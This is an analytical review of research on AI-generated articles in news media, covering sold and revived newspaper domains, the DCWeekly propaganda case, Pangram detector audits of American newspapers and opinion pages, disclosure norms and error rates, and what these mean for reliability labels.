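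The revived website of a closed newspaper can be even more misleading, because readers and raters have good reason to trust its name. Oregon Public Broadcasting reported in December 2024 on the Ashland Daily Tidings, an Oregon newspaper that had closed in 2023. Its website soon reappeared with AI-written articles under the names of real journalists who had nothing to do with it. A rater who looked up the bylines would have found these journalists' careers and earlier work, so this check, which usually exposes invented reporters, would have failed.

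Companies also buy titles that are still publishing. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) investigates Brown Brothers Media, which buys sites known for subjects such as space travel, parenting or business and then fills them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. The company said in 2025 that its network had passed 50 million page views a month, though outsiders can't easily verify this. Former insiders said it had dismissed a large share of its writers as it took up AI. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Dupré, 2026) lists the sites linked to the company, which researchers can check their own lists against.

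According to Dupré and Christian's *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, the company began deleting large amounts of content when the reporters started asking questions, and it had stopped publishing by September 30. A researcher collecting articles from these sites in August would have found a lot of AI text, but by October might have found little of it.

When a news site is sold and the new owner publishes AI-written articles, the effect on a comparison of AI use between reliable and unreliable sites depends on when the rater changes the site's label. While the site keeps its old reliable label, the articles count as AI use by reliable publishers, although the publisher who earned the label has gone. Once the rater lowers the label, the same articles count as AI use by unreliable sites, and if the rater lowered it because of the AI text, the comparison is circular. If the researcher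 applies the new label to the site's whole history, the original journalists' work also counts as unreliable. For example, Media Bias/Fact Check describes The Frisky as a once credible magazine, but anyone who matches a link from 2012 to the site's current rating will count that link as low in credibility.

Researchers can treat a sold domain as two sites, one before the sale and one after, each with its own label. They can often identify a change of owner from registration records, archived "about" pages, or a long gap in publication followed by a burst of articles on new subjects. Checking all 3,074 sites would be slow, but checking the 50 with the largest increases in AI-written articles would take a few days and would probably find most of the sales that affect the result.

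### One propaganda site before and after AI

Comparing a site with its own past avoids the need to sort sites into groups. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues did this in *Generative propaganda* (PNAS Nexus, 2025) with DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site largely copied its articles from other publishers until September 2023, when it began using a language model to rewrite them.

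After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of topics. The researchers also ran a survey experiment with articles from both periods and found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

The evidence is strongest for the volume of articles, because a sudden rise at the time of the switch has few other explanations. The wider range of topics is harder to attribute to AI, because the war between Israel and Hamas began only weeks later and the site's operators may have changed their priorities for reasons unrelated to their tools. The persuasion result compares rewritten articles with copied ones, many of them written by professional journalists, and matching their persuasiveness is a higher standard than matching propaganda that the site's own staff might have produced. The study also covers only one site, chosen because its use of AI had come to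 light, so it can't show how typical these changes are.

A source label would not have shown any of this. DCWeekly was unreliable both before and after it adopted AI, so its label would have stayed the same. Its larger output would not have given it more weight in an average that counts every site equally. A researcher would have had to count its articles, or the people who saw them, to notice that it was producing more propaganda.

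## AI-written articles in American newspapers

Newspapers that most raters would call reliable also publish AI-written articles. Russell and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between June 15 and September 15, 2025. It flagged 9.1 percent as wholly or partly AI-written. In spring 2023, Hanley and Durumeric's detector had flagged an average of 1.4 percent of articles on reliable sites.

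Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of the newspaper articles "AI-generated" and 3.9 percent "mixed", meaning some passages looked AI-written and others did not. Hanley and Durumeric did not try to detect AI text that a person had heavily edited, so the 5.2 percent is more comparable to their figure. But the two figures come from different detectors and different sites, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the growth since 2023.

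### The sample and the detector

Russell and colleagues started with a list of 6,175 newspaper websites. They kept the quarter that responded and had an active RSS feed, a machine-readable list of new articles. About twice a week, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each site.

They did not use source labels, but at least one outlet in their sample, the Argonaut, would deserve to be labeled unreliable. They describe it as an entirely AI-generated newspaper with invented reporters. A site like this could end up on a list of reliable sites if the list were compiled from a newspaper directory, as half of Hounsel and colleagues' list was.

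Pangram Labs, which makes the detector and took part in the study, reports a false positive rate of about 0.001 percent on news. Jabarian and Imas found 0.08 percent in a separate test. When Russell and colleagues ran the detector on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, it flagged five, or 0.10 percent. At that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged newspaper articles would be false positives. But the opinion pieces came from three national papers, and the detector might wrongly flag formulaic local reports more often.

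Russell and colleagues also ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human-written. GPTZero flagged 392 of the first group and 10 of the second. Pangram had labelled 5.2% of the whole sample AI-generated. If GPTZero's rates held across that sample, it would leave out articles making up 1.1% of the sample and add others making up 1.8%. The two detectors would therefore give similar totals but disagree about many individual articles.

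### What a single reliable label hides

The share of flagged articles varied enormously by newspaper, owner and subject.

| Articles | Share flagged as wholly or partly AI-written |
|---|---|
| News in the New York Times, Wall Street Journal and Washington Post | 0.7% |
| All articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Opinion pieces in the New York Times, Wall Street Journal and Washington Post | 4.6% |
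| All articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Articles in languages other than English | 31.0% |
| Sports in papers owned by CherryRoad Media | 37.8% |
| Science and technology in papers owned by Boone Newsmedia | 67.7% |
| Weather in papers owned by Advance Publications | 81% |

Giving all these newspapers the same reliability label would hide differences of as much as 80 percentage points between the eight rows. By comparison, Hanley and Durumeric measured a gap of only 0.83 points between the averages for unreliable and reliable sites.

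Circulation explains less than it appears to in the table. When each newspaper counts equally, the gap narrows, with averages of 8.5 percent for smaller papers and 5.0 percent for larger ones. The medians are only 2.9 and 1.8 percent, and a test comparing the papers' ranks showed no significant difference. A minority of small papers use AI heavily and raise the average, while many others use little or none. The comparison includes just 24 large papers, and most of the circulation figures date from around 2019.

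Ownership seems to matter more. Boone and CherryRoad both had overall rates above 15 percent, while Hearst and Nash Holdings, which owns the Washington Post, were below 1 percent. Individual habits matter too, since only 1,453 of the 34,608 writers in the sample had any flagged articles.

This variation can affect a comparison between reliable and unreliable sites. Suppose a researcher's list of reliable sites has 80 small papers, averaging 8.5 percent, and 20 large ones, averaging 5.0 percent. The list would average 7.8 percent. With 20 small papers and 80 large ones, it would average 5.7 percent. If unreliable sites averaged 7 percent, they would seem to use less AI than the reliable sites on the first list and more than those on the second. Reporting results separately by size and owner would reveal the problem.

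### Guest essays in leading papers

AI use can vary between the opinion and news sections of a single site. Russell and colleagues examined 44,803 opinion pieces from the New York Times, Wall Street Journal and Washington Post. The share that Pangram flagged rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025. In summer 2025 it was 4.6 percent, more than six times the rate for news in the same papers. The difference was largest at the Washington Post, with 5.5 percent for opinion and 0.55 percent for news, and smallest at the New York Times, with 2.9 percent for opinion and 1.8 percent for news.

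Guest contributors wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces, and most of the flagged pieces mixed human and AI text. Politicians, executives and scientists used AI the most, while established columnists had rates of AI use below 0.5 percent. Outside contributors don't get the supervision that staff reporters do, so a rater who judges a newspaper by its newsroom may learn little about its guest essays.

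Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reported in August that Pangram had labelled 10 of 310 recent guest pieces in the same three papers as AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written, or 16 percent in total. This is higher than the 4.6 percent from 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Russell and colleagues also counted columnists, who rarely use AI.

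The three papers have different rules. According to Albergotti, the New York Times prohibits AI in drafting guest essays, and the Washington Post makes guest writers confirm that they did not use it to create or manipulate their submissions. The Wall Street Journal published an essay that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI. Its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the decision, saying that what matters is whether the piece reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it.

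### Whether undisclosed AI text breaks the norm of attribution

Few newspapers tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that prohibited it, and 186 had none. Press Gazette reports that an earlier check found five disclosures in 100 articles.

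Russell and colleagues also collected 20,132 articles by ten reporters who had at least three flagged articles in the main sample. The share flagged rose from almost zero before ChatGPT to 40 percent in 2025, and none of the ten disclosed using AI. These reporters aren't typical, since the researchers chose them for their flagged articles. But the low share before ChatGPT is evidence that Pangram wasn't just reacting to their personal writing styles.

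Researchers define reliable sites partly by journalistic norms, including naming authors. Whether an undisclosed AI-written article breaks this norm depends on what a byline means. A reporter who checks an AI draft and answers for its errors has met the norm if a byline only identifies the person responsible, but not if it also identifies who wrote the article.

Politicians and executives have long put their names to essays that their staff wrote. Under the stricter interpretation, a researcher who says that undisclosed AI text breaks the norm should explain why undisclosed ghostwriting doesn't, or accept that both do. One possible reason to treat them differently is that a human ghostwriter can also check facts and answer an editor's questions. Gigot's position is closer to the looser interpretation, since it is more about whose argument an essay makes than who wrote its sentences.

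Apple's rules for Apple News say that publishers should disclose in a byline or co-byline when an article was generated by AI or with its help. Publishers need not disclose AI used only as a tool for tasks such as research or editing, if a journalist wrote the article and checked all the information. This is a sensible test for source labels too. An undisclosed AI-generated article would fail even if every fact was correct, but a reporter could use AI to correct their own article and still pass. Articles that Pangram labels as mixed could pass or fail, because the label does not show what the AI did.

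In a case from the Washington Post, Pangram scored an essay by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth, as 100 percent AI-written. Schnell told Albergotti that the ideas were his own and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers.

Newer tools can partly distinguish whether a text's ideas and its prose each came from a human or an AI. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on documents of known origin, including 8,539 with human ideas in AI-written prose. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the prose as AI-written in 82 percent of these and the ideas as human in 98 percent. Such a tool could help researchers apply Gigot's standard, but it would not show whether the named author had checked the facts.

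Reporters can also publish AI text without knowing it. In a separate analysis of 30,462 articles with quotations long enough to test, Russell and colleagues found an apparently AI-written quotation in 3.4 percent of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written. Press releases are a likely source. In a report for Pangram Labs, *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, Aerts (2026) found AI text in 48 percent of the releases on PR Newswire in June 2026, roughly double the rate a year earlier. A newspaper that reprints a release under a reporter's name misattributes the text, even if a person wrote the release.

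### How raters treat undisclosed AI

Undisclosed AI content can make a site fail two of NewsGuard's nine criteria, but a site that fails only two still scores at least 60 and counts as reliable. Undisclosed AI content can therefore move a newspaper from reliable to unreliable only if the paper also fails another criterion.

NewsGuard's list of AI content farms is unlikely to include most of these newspapers either, because it only covers sites where AI produces a substantial portion of the content. At half of the smaller papers, less than 3 percent of articles were flagged. NewsGuard's *Report March 2026* (2026) lists undisclosed AI-generated content and unreliable news as separate things that advertisers may want to avoid. Researchers could likewise record AI disclosure as a separate variable, rather than only as part of a reliability score.

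Older labels, including those of Grinberg and colleagues and Hounsel and colleagues, predate ChatGPT and have no such rule. An AI-written article under a real reporter's name would pass a check that requires only a byline.

### How often AI-written news is wrong

An undisclosed AI-written article can still be accurate. Russell and colleagues compared error rates in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim (a fluent statement that is factually wrong or unfaithful to its source) in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones.

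Some of the errors were serious. One article contained quotations from a public meeting that did not match the transcript. Another said 52 percent of adult women in the United States were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the true figure was 19 percent. A newspaper's article about its own history said the paper was printed five days a week, when it was printed only two.

The difference is too large to be due to chance. The true rates could plausibly be from 32 to 51 percent for AI-generated articles and from 2 to 11 percent for human-written ones. The cause is less certain. The AI-generated articles may have come more often from understaffed newspapers, which might make more mistakes even without AI. Russell and colleagues also do not report hiding Pangram's labels from the fact-checkers, who may search harder for errors when they expect them. Comparing articles on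 the same subjects from the same newspapers, with the labels hidden, would give a better estimate of AI's effect.

A single wrong date was enough for an article to count as having an error, so the results do not mean that 41 percent of AI-generated articles are false. Park and colleagues required far more to call an article mostly false. If the two error rates held across the full sample, 4.5 percent of all articles would be human-written with an error and 2.1 percent would be AI-generated with one. Most articles with errors would be human-written because human-written articles are so much more common. AI-generated articles would make up about a third of the articles with errors, despite being a twentieth of the total. These figures leave out mixed articles, which the reviewers did not check.

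### Weather, sports and translation

Some uses of AI carry little risk. A program that turns a table of temperatures, share prices or match scores into a few sentences works from reliable data and is unlikely to invent a quotation. Russell and colleagues accept that such articles can make news better and more accessible, and they note that Advance discloses its use of AI for weather reports. These uses are plausibly harmless, but the researchers' review does not give separate error rates for them.

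Pangram's average AI score was highest for weather, at 27.7 percent, but weather made up only 0.76 percent of all articles. If the average score is close to the share flagged, weather reports made up about 2 percent of the flagged articles. Automated match reports and market summaries could account for many more, because sports and business together made up 22 percent of the sample. Pangram also flagged 11.7 percent of health articles, where mistakes can do more harm, compared with 5.2 percent of articles on crime and justice and 4.3 percent of those on war.

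Machine translation probably does not explain why Pangram flagged 31 percent of the articles in other languages but only 8 percent of those in English. Russell and colleagues tested this explanation because most of the flagged non-English articles were in Spanish, and small bilingual papers have good reason to translate their reports by machine. They used a language model to translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran the detector again. In Spanish, it newly flagged only 4 of the 100 human-written articles. Translation more often hid AI text, since the detector classified 32 of the 200 articles it had flagged in English as human-written in Spanish.

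Machine translation of human-written articles therefore probably explains only a small part of the 31 percent. But another translation program might leave more traces, and the researchers treat these findings as exploratory. About 16 percent of all flagged articles in the sample were in other languages, so even if all of them were harmless translations, most of the AI use would remain.

### Whether the gap between reliable and unreliable sites has changed

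No 2026 study appears to have used newer detectors to compare AI-written news on reliable and unreliable sites, so it is unknown whether the gap that Hanley and Durumeric measured in 2023 has grown, closed or reversed.

The newspaper audit can't show whether unreliable sites still publish a larger share of AI-written articles than newspapers do, because it has no group of unreliable sites. In spring 2023, an average of 2.22 percent of articles on such sites were AI-written. To match the newspapers of summer 2025, that share would need to have risen to 2.4 times its 2023 level if only AI-generated articles count, or 4.1 times if mixed ones count too. Either increase is possible, given how fast AI text has spread elsewhere.

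Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a study by the company Graphite, which ran three AI detectors on 55,400 English-language articles and listicles from the web. The share of new pieces written mainly by AI reached 48 percent within two years of ChatGPT's release and has stayed at around half since early 2025. This is far above the newspapers' 9.1 percent, but the web sample includes many kinds of sites that do not publish news.

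Visokay and colleagues studied the whole public web, including old pages. After correcting for detector errors, they estimated that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6 percent on the most central sites, those with the most links from other well-linked sites, and 27.5 percent on the least central. The difference hardly changed when they controlled for language, page length and type of domain.

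Most unreliable sites in Hanley and Durumeric's study were obscure, and obscure sites of all kinds now contain more AI text. A new comparison could therefore find more AI use on unreliable sites even if reliability itself made no difference. Small local newspapers may also contain more AI text, which would raise the average for reliable sites. *Echoes of Automation*, a study of more than 40,000 articles from major, local and college outlets, found the largest increases in AI use in local and college news.

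Russell and colleagues are continuing their audit. According to AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026), they have added articles published through June 12, 2026, and rescored the older ones with a newer version of Pangram. Using the same version for all the articles keeps a change of detector from being mistaken for a change in the news. They have also released the data, so other researchers could match the newspapers to source labels, but those researchers would need to add a sample of unreliable sites and run the same version of the detector on both groups.
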